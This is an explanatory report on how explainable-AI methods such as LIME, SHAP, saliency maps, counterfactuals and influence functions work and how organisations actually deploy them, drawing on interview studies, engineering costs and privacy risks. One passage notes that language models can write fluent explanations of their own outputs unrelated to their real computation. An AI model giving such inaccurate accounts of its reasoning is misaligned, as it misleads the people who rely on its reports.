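# Has explainable AI delivered understandable, trustworthy and controllable systems in practice?

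## What explainable AI promised and how its methods work

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field that studies methods to help people understand, appropriately trust and manage machine-learning systems. Lenders, hospitals and courts use such systems to help make decisions about people, and often nobody, including the developers, can say how a system produced a particular output. The usual definition of the field comes from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA's XAI programme ran from 2017 to 2021, according to the retrospective *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021).

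In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman, a research fellow at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, judged that after years of work explainable AI had generally struggled to achieve "understandable, trustworthy, and controllable AI in practice". She could be right for several reasons. Explanations might misdescribe the model, or describe it accurately without helping anyone make better decisions. They might also work well enough, but organisations might not share them.

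### Why a trained network is hard to read

Early AI programs applied logical rules to symbols that a person could more or less read, so they could print a trace of their reasoning. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, recall that even these traces fell short of what users needed, because a summary of a program's inner workings is not in itself an explanation. Machine learning then replaced the readable rules with numerical weights. Developers choose a model's design and training data, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data. Nobody picks the individual values, and a single weight usually doesn't represent a recognizable concept such as "missed a payment".

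Even small neural networks are hard to understand. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained one to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. It had 40 hidden neurons and, by their count, 941 weights. Those weights would fit on a few sheets of paper, but a reader couldn't make sense of them, because the effect of each weight depends on the others and people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. Leading image-recognition networks of the time had more than ten million weights.

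Secrecy can make a model just as opaque. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "black box" both for functions too complicated to follow and for proprietary ones. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again.

### Turning the promises into measurements

A system is understandable to someone who can predict or correctly describe its behaviour. Researchers can test this by showing people new cases and asking what the model will do or when it will fail. Gunning and Aha's evaluation framework includes such tests under the heading of the user's "mental model". It also includes ratings of how clear and useful people find an explanation, but these do not measure understanding, since a person can find an explanation satisfying and still mispredict the model.

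More trust is not always better. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) defines trustworthiness as the extent to which people can reasonably trust a model's outputs. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance. A doctor who accepts every recommendation from a system that is right 80 percent of the time will also be right 80 percent of the time, but will not be separating good advice from bad. An explanation is useful here only if it helps the doctor reject some of the wrong recommendations without also rejecting correct ones.

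Control means that someone can use an explanation to change the model's behaviour or the decision. DARPA wanted users "perhaps" to learn how to correct a system's mistakes, but described that capability as beyond most machine-learning techniques of the time. Gunning and Aha's framework lists it as "extra credit". It may be fair to criticise XAI for not producing controllable systems, but DARPA, its main military sponsor, treated that goal as optional.

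Control means something different for a person affected by a decision. Wachter and colleagues say explanations should help such a person understand the decision, contest it, and learn what would have to change for a better result. Recourse is a realistic step the person could take to get a different decision.

All of these measures need a comparison. The DARPA programme's evaluator, the Naval Research Laboratory, planned to compare people using a system with explanations, the same system without them, the same system with partial ones, and a strong conventional system that offers none. Removing the explanations isolates what they contribute, while the comparison with the conventional system shows whether developers gave up accuracy to make their model explainable.

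### Scoring the inputs: LIME, Shapley values and saliency maps

Most XAI methods are post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure generates an explanation of the model after training. The explanation may be local, covering one output, or global, covering the model's overall behaviour. The most common local method is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score for its contribution to the output.

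Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates a complicated model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case. Take a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". To explain its label for one post, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each copy. It gives more weight to copies that stay close to the original. Then it fits a linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from the presence or absence of a handful of words, and the numbers in that formula are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

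$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where the first term measures how badly *g* mimics the original model *f* near the case *x*, with closeness given by π, and the second penalises complexity. The procedure never looks inside *f*, so it works on any model. The price is that its formula holds, at best, only near that one case. Where the model bends sharply even there, no linear formula will describe it well.

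The newsgroup classifier scored 94 percent on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. The classifier's accuracy was 57.3 percent on web pages about religion gathered from elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues then showed explanations to crowd workers with no background in machine learning, who exercised a modest form of control by marking irrelevant words for deletion, which improved the classifier.

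In another test they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing explanations and 3 did afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. But the students had all taken a machine-learning course, and the classifier had a single large fault that was easy to see once the explanations highlighted the snow, which made the test easier than one with subtler faults.

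LIME's scores depend on choices such as how to measure closeness. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed a more principled way to divide credit for a prediction among features, borrowed from the part of game theory on how partners should share a joint gain. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. SHAP is the common software method for estimating it.

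For example, suppose a loan model uses two features, income and payment history. It gives a score of 20 with neither feature, 40 with income alone, 50 with payment history alone and 90 with both.

| Order in which features are added | Income adds | Payment history adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then payment history | 40 − 20 = 20 | 90 − 40 = 50 |
| Payment history, then income | 90 − 50 = 40 | 50 − 20 = 30 |
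| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 40 |

The two values sum to 70, exactly the gain from 20 to 90. With more features the same average is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

*F* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of features that excludes feature *i*, and *f*(*S*) is the model's output when it knows only the features in *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up a score for each feature, only this one satisfies all three of the following conditions. The scores must sum to the output, absent features must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to the output in every combination.

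Income's score of 30 does not match the effect of any single step in the table, since income adds 20 points when it comes first and 40 when it comes second. Alone, income is worth 20 points and payment history 30. The remaining 20 arise only when the model has both, so the Shapley method splits them evenly. An applicant also cannot use the score to work out what a pay rise would do. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP substitutes the model's average output over the values that the missing feature might take. To make that practical, the software often assumes that features are independent of one another, which is doubtful for income and payment history.

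For images, the usual attribution is a saliency map, a heatmap over the pixels. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took a network's score for a class, such as "husky", and computed how fast it would change with a tiny change to each pixel. One backward pass through the network gives this derivative for every pixel. Bright areas on the map mark the pixels where a small change would move the score most. The map is quick to make and shows which pixels the score is sensitive to, but not how the network uses them. Rudin gives an example in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", made from the same photograph of a dog, look nearly identical, so anyone who saw only the husky map would be wrongly reassured.

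### Changing the input or the training data

An applicant who has just lost a loan may have little use for a list of scores. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations instead, which state a small change to the input that would have changed the output. In their example, the bank tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. To find such a statement, the software reverses the logic of training. It holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input, looking for a new input *x′* that makes

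$$\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

as small as possible. The first part is the gap between the model's output and the desired output *y′*, and *d* is the distance from the person's real data. The software raises λ step by step until the output comes close enough to the target.

The results depend heavily on how "near" is defined. When Wachter and colleagues used ordinary squared distance on their law-school network, one suggested student had a grade average of −1.6. They got sensible answers by dividing each change by the typical spread of that feature and adding up the absolute values, which also favours changing fewer features. One student could reach an average predicted grade by scoring 34.0 on the entrance exam. For the Black students in the sample, the nearest change involved a higher exam score and being white. This was useful evidence that the network's predictions depended on race,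 but it described a change the students could not make. Wachter and colleagues also warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race played no part.

Influence functions trace an output back to the training data. The underlying question is what the model would have predicted had it never seen a given example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoid retraining the model for every example by estimating the effect of giving one example slightly more weight:

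$$-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The two gradients measure how small changes in the weights would affect the model's error on the test case and on the training example. *H* describes how the total training error curves around the trained model, and so how far the weights would move. Conventions for the sign of the score differ. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and a negative score means that removal should raise it.

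The derivation assumes that training has found the single best set of weights on a smooth, bowl-shaped error surface, which is true for some simple models but not for deep networks. Koh and Liang checked the estimates against actual retraining on images of handwritten digits and found that the predicted changes closely matched the real ones for a simple linear classifier. They report that the estimates are still informative for networks that break the assumptions.

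### Models that people can read directly

Rudin proposes using interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. These models, such as short scoring tables or a few if-then rules, are simple enough for a person to follow how they reach an output. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. With that many entries, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires will contain an error if clerks mistype one entry in a hundred.

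The main objection to post hoc methods is that their explanations may not be faithful, meaning they may not accurately describe what the model computed. Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would be the model itself, which would make the black box unnecessary. Any less faithful explanation misdescribes some part of the computation, and the reader cannot tell which part. A stand-in model can also give the same outputs as the black box for different reasons. Age and criminal history correlate with race in US data, so a stand-in that uses race could match a black box that does not take race as an input, and a defendant would then receive a false explanation of the prediction.

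This argument applies most strongly to surrogates and attributions that people treat as the model's reasons. A counterfactual is a narrower claim, which the bank can check by running the model on the altered application. It may be enough of an explanation for an applicant who wants to get the loan next year, but not for one who wants to know if the refusal was fair.

Researchers disagree about how much accuracy is lost by making a model interpretable. DARPA saw an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability and illustrated it with a graph. Rudin objects that the graph has no units and was not based on data, and Gunning and Aha themselves call their version "notional". Rudin's counter-evidence comes mostly from tables of meaningful features such as age, debts and past arrests, where simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. Rudin is more tentative about images,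 granting that deep learning has large advantages there and that interpretability is much harder to define.

### Who counts as the end user

DARPA wrote its promises for an "end user", and gave as examples an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from an algorithm and a test operator of an autonomous vehicle. Its programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, refers to "future warfighters". These are trained people who use the system repeatedly in their jobs and can overrule it. Policy writing usually applies the term to different people. Newman's users, for example, include people who want to know which late payment lowered their credit score. Bhatt and colleagues use the term both for anyone who makes a decision based on a model's output and for people the model affects.

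A decision-maker is a professional, such as a loan officer or a doctor, who acts on a system's output. An end user is the customer, patient, applicant or member of the public who receives the output or is affected by it. The same explanation can succeed for one group and fail for another. If Shapley values help a loan officer notice that the model has misjudged an unusual case, the explanation has worked for the officer and for DARPA's purposes. But if the bank never shows those values to applicants, the explanation has failed by Newman's standard. Conversely, a letter with a good counterfactual can help a refused applicant plan without helping the bank's engineers judge whether the model is sound.

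### What different kinds of evidence can show

Interviews with organisations can show who receives explanations and why, but not whether the explanations are accurate. Engineering measurements of time and cost help show whether a company could give an applicant a good explanation while the applicant waits. Mathematical proofs show what a method cannot guarantee, but a failure that is possible in principle may be rare in practice. To see how often it happens, researchers can test faithfulness most directly by building a fault into a model, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with the snow, and checking whether the explanation reveals it.

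None of this measures what people do with an explanation. Gunning and Aha conclude that measuring explainability requires experiments with people, though they concede that an automatic score would be convenient. Because these experiments use different tasks and scales, reviewers often convert results into a standardised mean difference (SMD), the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores. If people with explanations average 75 points, people without them average 70, and the spread is 10, the SMD is 0.5. An experiment that randomly assigns explanations can show that they caused a gain in understanding or in appropriate reliance. Its results may apply less well to a busy doctor, so studies of professionals and of systems in use also matter, even when their comparisons are less well controlled.

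Showing that explanations give people control requires evidence that they lead to change. For developers, that evidence comes from using an explanation to repair or steer a model, then checking whether its behaviour changed. For end users, the legal record shows what explanations they can demand and whether having one has ever helped them overturn a decision. Language models complicate matters because they can write fluent, plausible explanations of their own outputs that may have little to do with the computation behind them. Researchers therefore have to test these explanations against the model's behaviour, for instance by changing a fact that an explanation cites and seeing whether the answer changes.

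## Interviews with organisations: who receives the explanations

Newman argues in the Brookings commentary that organisations have not settled what explanations are for, so they default to engineers' purposes. Newman compares the aims of three groups, using a 2018 survey published by the engineering body IEEE, an overview of DARPA's programme, and a policy briefing from the Royal Society, the UK's science academy. Engineers want to check that a model works, control it, improve it and perhaps learn something new from it. People who deploy a system want to know why it produces its outputs and where it is weak, so they can tell when to rely on it. Governance bodies want public confidence, protection against bias, compliance with the rules, and some say for the people affected.

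These aims can conflict. An engineer who finds that a credit model relies on a spurious pattern can fix it quietly, and may have little incentive to tell anyone. A regulator or an applicant would want to know about the pattern and the plan for fixing it.

Newman also argues that explanations will not earn trust without testing, independent audits and someone accountable for the results. Newman's example is a simple algorithm that assigned exam grades to students in England. Students protested when they learned that it gave weight to each school's past results, which favoured rich schools. The explanation gave them a good reason to distrust the algorithm, but they could not fix it themselves.

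Newman bases the claims about practice on two interview studies from 2020 and one machine-learning engineer's account, and collected no new data. The engineer reported using explanations successfully for debugging but not for engaging users.

### Who received explanations in 2020

Bhatt and colleagues ran the larger of the two studies, which had two sets of interviews. The first covered about 20 data scientists in technology and financial services whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. Most struggled to find out why their models did badly on certain inputs, and hoped explanations would help. Some wanted to know how shifts in the incoming data would affect a model's outputs, and those in finance needed material for internal audits. They also wanted explanations for people outside their organisations. One company wanted to give customers reasons for its underwriting decisions, and another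 needed to answer complaints.

The second set covered about 30 people at about 20 organisations, and asked what they had actually deployed. Feature attribution was the most common method, usually in the form of Shapley values. Bhatt and colleagues list eight deployments:

| Field | What the model did | Type of explanation | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Predicted loan repayment | Feature attribution | Loan officers |
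| Insurance | Assessed risk | Feature attribution | Risk analysts |
| Content moderation | Flagged malicious reviews | Feature attribution | Content moderators |
| Finance | Guided cash distribution | Feature attribution | Engineers |
| Facial recognition | Detected smiles | Feature attribution | Engineers |
| Content moderation | Judged the sentiment of posts | Feature attribution | Quality-assurance engineers |
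| Healthcare | Supported access to Medicare | Counterfactual | Engineers |
| Content moderation | Detected objects in images | Smallest change that fools the model | Quality-assurance engineers |

Five of the eight examples served engineers, three served professionals who act on the output, and none served applicants, patients or the public. Because the examples were selected, these counts don't show how common each audience is, but Bhatt and colleagues report that the interviews as a whole overwhelmingly showed the same pattern.

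By DARPA's standard, the loan officers, risk analysts and moderators were end users who received explanations. The finding is much worse for XAI by Newman's standard.

No interviewee had deployed a global method, though some had studied them in research. This gap matters most for governance. A feature attribution may show a loan officer why one application scored badly, but whether the model treats a whole group of applicants unfairly depends on its overall behaviour, which explanations of single cases reveal only piecemeal.

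Thirty people is a small sample. Most of their organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the industry. The absence of explanations for the public is more significant in this sample than it would be in a random one, because the Partnership's members have presumably thought about transparency more than most companies have and should, if anything, be more likely to offer such explanations.

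The design also has weaknesses. All the evidence is self-reported. About a third of the interviewees were executives, who may not know what their engineers do day to day, and some were professors describing companies they had advised. Several authors worked for firms that sell explanation tools, and one of those firms, Fiddler Labs, led the first set of interviews. Such firms have an interest in finding that data scientists need help with debugging, but less to gain from finding that explanations rarely reach customers.

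### A credit explanation that stopped short of the applicant

The study's most detailed case is a company that Bhatt and colleagues call Organization A, which explains credit-risk models for financial institutions. In their account, an institution's data scientists first train a model to the accuracy they want, and risk analysts stress-test it. Loan officers and other decision-makers then look over its outputs and decide whether to override them. Organization A generates Shapley values only after these steps. Risk analysts review the values before launch to check that the model relies on the features a human would use for the same task.

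Decision-makers can see the Shapley values. Organization A does not yet show them to applicants as reasons for the model's output, but hopes to eventually. The institution's customer-support staff can use them when talking to an applicant, after converting each score into a percentage. Scores of +11, −6 and +3 for three features, for instance, would become 55, 30 and 15 percent of the total, ignoring the signs. In Bhatt and colleagues' illustration, the applicant would learn that age decided 55 percent of the outcome and correlated positively with it.

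An applicant probably couldn't do much with that, since nobody can change their age. An applicant could also easily mistake the 55 percent, which is a share of the scores, for a share of the reasons. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations were interested in counterfactuals partly because end users find them easier to understand, but the one counterfactual deployment in their table was for engineers.

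The risk analysts' check has a weakness, because a surprising explanation can mean either that the method is faulty or that the model has learned something absurd, and the analysts are looking for the second. Organization A found that LIME often gave unexpected explanations that did not fit human intuition, and Bhatt and colleagues report that organisations generally treat experts' judgment as the implicit ground truth for explanations. But a company that chooses its method because the results look sensible may end up with one that hides the model's faults. A data scientist in finance, interviewed by Hong, Hullman and Bertini for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), gave a better reason to avoid LIME. Its results changed considerably with the random seed, which is a defect whatever the model has learned, while SHAP's were consistent.

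Organisations gave technical reasons for not showing explanations to the public, including speed, quality and privacy. More basically, Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations had no framework for deciding why they wanted an explanation. One research scientist felt that senior managers had promoted explainability heavily and that in some places it had become a box to tick.

### Explanations for colleagues and professional users

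Newman's other main source is *Questioning the AI*, for which Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers and other user-experience staff at IBM. Of the products they worked on, 68.8 percent offered some general description of the data or algorithm, and 37.5 percent explained individual decisions (consistent with 11 and 6 products out of 16). So explanations did reach users of a fair number of these products. But Liao and colleagues had chosen products for tasks such as analytics and decision support, and the users in their examples are mostly professionals, such as doctors and supply-chain managers.

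These users wanted reasons they could act on. A supply-chain manager who learns that a delivery will be late needs to know whether the cause is the weather, which they can't change, or something a phone call could fix. A designer of a clinical tool reported that doctors disliked explanations that only gave the system's own rationale for them to accept or reject. The team instead showed them statements from medical papers that matched the patient, the evidence a doctor would have looked for anyway. This could well help a doctor judge a recommendation, even if it reveals little about how the system reached it.

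Explanations also conflicted with other goals. Product teams worried about exposing proprietary data and about the legal and marketing consequences of revealing how an algorithm worked. One designer found that doctors cared most about not having their workflow interrupted. Other designers said that explanations sometimes exposed reasoning that users thought wrong or outdated, which discouraged them from using the product. The designers saw this as a drawback, though it may be appropriate for users to rely less on a system because its reasoning is bad. Liao and colleagues note that product teams were often more concerned about users trusting the system too little, and wanted explanations to increase adoption.

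IBM researchers ran this study on IBM staff, and Bhatt and colleagues' paper also had an author at IBM Research, so Newman's two main sources are not fully independent. Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies in banking, healthcare, transport and other industries, which provides a useful check. They recruited through acquaintances and then through those people's contacts, which tends to produce a like-minded sample.

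The people Hong and colleagues interviewed described three roles. Builders develop the model. "Breakers", such as domain experts, product managers and auditors, look for problems with it. Consumers use its output, and many interviewees said these were often employees of the same company. At one bank that lends to businesses, the main consumers were customer representatives, who needed a reason to give when the bank refused a loan. They also wanted to approve more loans, so they looked for explanations that suggested how to turn a refusal into an approval. Customers might get some recourse this way, through the representatives. Hong and colleagues interviewed no customers, so it is unclear how much of the explanation reached them.

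Explanations also helped build trust between colleagues, a use that Newman's three lists do not really cover. The data scientist who complained about LIME had spent years giving internal audit and compliance teams the plots and information they needed to follow the models. As these teams grew more comfortable, the modelling team gained more freedom over which models to use and faced less demanding monitoring. This was a sensible way to direct the auditors' attention if the explanations were accurate, but inaccurate explanations would have weakened one of the checks that Newman wants to strengthen.

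### Interviews and surveys since 2024

Later studies describe much the same tools and many of the same difficulties. In *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. The practitioners often used SHAP and LIME to understand their own models but typically needed something tailored for other audiences, and communicating with non-technical people was a recurring problem.

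Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people, mostly from industry, about systems that process text. The most common motive for using explanations was to justify a model's outputs, often to win the trust of users or clients. Seven said explainability had been a main requirement in their work. All 15 had used SHAP, LIME or similar methods, and 11 found their methods insufficient for their goals. The researchers had contacted 94 experts to get 15 interviews, so people with a strong interest in the subject, or complaints about it, may be over-represented.

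In finance, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed 20 professionals, including executives, developers and regulators, between April and November 2025. Interviewees regarded accuracy and compliance as non-negotiable and saw a system without them as a liability, however well it could be explained. Cost and speed then determined what was practical, and ease of understanding affected whether staff would adopt the tool. The paper also describes financial institutions experimenting with language models that turn SHAP values into prose. The readers it mentions are relationship managers, call-centre staff and compliance officers, so explanations are getting closer to customers but still go to employees first. The study deliberately excludes the public.

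The most direct recent figures on audiences come from *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 34 people with experience of post hoc methods. When asked whom their explanations were for, 21 named machine-learning researchers and practitioners, 17 experts in other fields, and 10 non-experts, with more than one answer allowed. Bhatt and colleagues' table includes no non-experts, but the two results measure different things. The survey asked about intended audiences in a recent project, and 24 respondents were academics, whose projects may never have had a customer. Fifteen respondents had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users.

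Researchers may be partly responsible for that last problem. Moshkovitz and colleagues also had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from leading machine-learning conferences. About 77 percent proposed a new method, and only 11 percent claimed to have run a user study. The model's classifications matched human answers in 88 percent of a sample of 25, so these figures are approximate.

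For *AI Explainability*, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of 30 experts in 2025 whether effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability, and 77 percent disagreed that it does. Several warned that overseers who cannot understand a system will rubber-stamp its decisions. Others pointed out that some modern systems are too complex to explain in any detail, in which case organisations must rely on strong oversight. This supports Newman's view that explanation and accountability depend on each other, but the responses are opinions about what organisations should do and do not show how many people receive explanations or who they are.

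More practitioners now seem to want explanations to reach people outside the company, but they still find this difficult. We can't conclude that nothing has changed since 2020, because nobody has gone back to the organisations Bhatt and colleagues interviewed, and none of the later studies counts how many deployed systems explain their outputs to the people they affect.

### Is debugging a success in its own right?

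Someone could accept all these findings and still think Newman's verdict too harsh, because engineers are the people best placed to change a model. Suppose explanations show them that a detector for raised cheeks relies on the mouth, as happened at one of Bhatt and colleagues' organisations. If they correct it, everyone the system later judges benefits, including people who never see an explanation. Most loan applicants would probably prefer a sound model to a clear account of a bad one. Newman accepts that XAI has served two of the engineers' aims fairly well, checking that models work and improving them, and these are already part of what "controllable" means.

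In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 26 of the 34 respondents said that explanations had helped significantly or moderately with their goals. Yet 15 did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that satisfied users may have been more likely to take part, and that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. The survey is decent evidence that engineers find explanation tools worth using, but much weaker evidence that the faults they find are real.

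Another nine respondents had used only interpretable models. Seven of them reported significant help and two reported moderate help, while 15 of the 34 who used post hoc methods reported significant help. This fits Rudin's case for interpretable models, but the group of nine is very small, and Rudin co-authored the survey.

Even if the debugging works, outsiders cannot verify that it does. Applicants have to trust a lender that says its engineers have checked the model. Newman's proposal for independent audits would help, because an auditor with access to the model could test it on the applicants' behalf, without requiring them to interpret Shapley values.

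## Engineering evidence: why end users rarely get good explanations in real time

An engineer debugging a model can leave a slow explanation running overnight, but a loan applicant on a website will wait a few seconds at most. This may be part of the reason explanations mostly go to engineers. The technical obstacles that Bhatt and colleagues heard about were speed, quality and privacy. Faster algorithms have since removed much of the speed problem, but they do little about quality or privacy.

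### What an exact answer costs

To compute Shapley values exactly, the software needs the model's output for every subset of inputs. Each additional input doubles the number of subsets, so a model with 30 inputs has 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. At one millisecond per model run, a single applicant's explanation would take about 12 days. The software usually also fills in missing inputs with values from a sample of other people. With a sample of 100 people, each subset needs 100 runs, and the time rises to more than three years.

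In practice the software tries only some of the subsets. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, picks mostly very small and very large ones, where the effect of a single input is easiest to see, and then finds the scores that best fit the model's outputs. These scores are estimates with random error. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues note in *QuadraSHAP* (2026) that under the usual guarantees the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. A rough estimate takes few samples, but if an applicant's top two factors have nearly equal scores, they may swap places when the software runs again.

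Influence functions, which trace an output back to the training data, are expensive for a different reason. Their formula combines the gradients for the test case and for a training example with the inverse of the matrix

$$H=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla^{2}L(z_i)$$

where *L*(*z*ᵢ) is the model's error on training example *i* and *n* is the number of training examples. Each gradient is a list with one number per weight in the model. *H* is a table of second derivatives with one entry for every pair of weights, and the method needs it because a shift in one weight changes the best value of the others. For Wachter and colleagues' law-school network, with its 941 weights, *H* has 885,481 entries, which a laptop can handle. A network with a million weights is small by current standards, but its *H* has a trillion entries and fills four terabytes at four bytes each. The software must also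 invert *H*, and with standard methods the work grows with the cube of the matrix's width. Anyone who applies influence functions to a large network has to approximate.

### When speed was not the only problem

One organisation that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed used influence functions to explain insurance risk models. It hoped to show drivers how their insurer priced similar drivers, but calculating the Hessian matrix, *H*, took too long. A worse problem was that, when the organisation let the procedure finish, many of the most influential training examples were anomalous drivers who came up as important for every customer.

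This happens because the formula gives higher scores to long gradients as well as to gradients that point the same way as the customer's. If we ignore *H*, a driver much like the customer might have a gradient of length 1 that matches the customer's direction at 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match, and would score 0.9. An outlier whose gradient matches at only 0.1 but is 50 times as long would score 5. The outlier may well have more influence on the model, since removing it could shift everybody's premium. But influence doesn't measure similarity, and the customer wanted to hear about similar drivers.

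Researchers now often scale all gradients to the same length, which stops the outliers from dominating but can introduce a new distortion. When Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this with language models in *Under the Influence*, 22 percent of the top results for factual questions were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They suspect that the scaling gives too much weight to a single name in a very short text.

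A second organisation wanted to flag errors in applications for Medicare (the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65) and explain how to correct them. Counterfactuals suit this purpose, but the ones its software found were not always feasible.

The search for a counterfactual looks for the smallest change in the inputs that would change the model's decision, regardless of whether a person could make that change. If a credit model uses age, the nearest approved case to a refused 24-year-old may be a 27-year-old with the same finances. If it counts late payments, the nearest approved case may have one fewer, though the applicant can't undo a late payment. The software also varies each input independently, so it might suggest two more years in the current job at the same age. Some combinations match no real applicant, and the model's output for them means little because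 its training data contained nothing similar.

The remedy is to search only among permitted changes:

$$\min_{c\,\in\,A}\; d(x,c)\quad\text{such that}\quad f(c)\neq f(x)$$

Here *x* is the person's real data, *c* is the altered version and *A* is the set of changes that someone has judged possible. The Medicare organisation used its training data to steer the search towards realistic cases and built an interface in which domain experts could set the constraints. Setting them takes expert time for every new application. The constraints also don't account for how hard each change is, so if the distance measure treats a large pay rise as equal to paying off a credit card, the method will recommend the wrong one to many people. Sometimes *A* contains no change that would flip the decision. The honest explanation is then that the applicant can do nothing for now, which is useful to know but which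 a company may be reluctant to give.

Bhatt and colleagues found that many existing techniques simply returned the closest training example with a different outcome. That example is realistic because it is a real case, but the approved applicant may still be older or have a different history than the rejected one. Returning it also discloses one applicant's record to another.

The third case is a firm that detects facial expressions in video of people driving. Its engineers used heatmaps to check that a smile detector looked at the driver's mouth, and on very small datasets they could work out why it reported smiles that were not there. They could also review the heatmaps for one video in sequence. But the firm had 100 million frames, and viewing one heatmap per second without a break would take more than three years.

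The firm's vice president of AI thought an average of the heatmaps was almost worthless. Averaging Shapley values makes sense for a table of loan applications, where the income column means the same thing in every row, but a pixel in the middle of a video frame may show a mouth in one frame and a hand in the next. The firm considered grouping similar heatmaps automatically, but people would still have had to work out what each group meant.

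To detect drowsiness, the firm used an approach closer to Rudin's proposal. Separate networks detect signs such as closed eyes and yawns, and a simple model combines them. That final step is readable, and a driver could understand an explanation such as "your eyes were closed". The networks that detect the closed eyes remain black boxes, and the firm had not shown any of its heatmaps to drivers.

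### What an explanation can give away

Three of the organisations raised data privacy concerns with Bhatt and colleagues. In the Brookings commentary, Newman adds that explanations may help competitors copy a proprietary model.

Explanations can make a secret model easier to copy. If a lender's score is a weighted sum of 30 inputs plus a constant, a competitor who sees only the scores needs 31 well-chosen applications to work out the formula. A single explanation that reports how fast the score changes with each input reveals all 30 weights, and the competitor can then calculate the constant from the score. A neural network is harder to copy because each explanation describes it only near one case. But every explanation still gives the copier more information than an approval or refusal alone. A counterfactual, for example, shows a point close to the boundary between approval and refusal.

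Influence functions expose training data most directly, because they output a list of training examples. The insurance organisation would have been describing past drivers to its customers, and the outliers it kept finding are the drivers easiest to recognise, even without names. Other explanations leak training data less obviously. Models often fit the cases they trained on more closely than new ones, and an attacker can look for signs of this in an explanation to guess whether a person's record was in the training data.

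One protection is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that including or leaving out any one person's record barely changes the probability of any result. Bhatt and colleagues point to a method that trains a model this way and generates local and global explanations from it. The noise hides some real patterns along with the private details, so the explanations faithfully describe a model that is usually less accurate, especially if the privacy guarantee is strong or the dataset is small.

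Companies can protect a trade secret without withholding explanations altogether. They can limit the number of requests, which has little effect on honest applicants because they need only one explanation, while someone trying to copy the model needs many. Rounding the scores or listing only the main factors also helps, though the applicant learns less. Privacy is a good reason not to show people influential training examples, but it seems a much weaker reason to withhold scores for the applicant's own data.

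### Tables of data: fast since 2018

Many models for tabular data are tree ensembles, which add up the numerical outputs of hundreds or thousands of decision trees. Each tree sorts a case through a series of yes-or-no questions to an endpoint, or leaf, that holds the tree's output. Each leaf depends only on the few inputs along its path, so huge numbers of subsets of inputs give the same result. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses this to compute Shapley values exactly. Its algorithm, TreeSHAP, passes through each tree once and tracks what share of the subsets of each size would reach each leaf.

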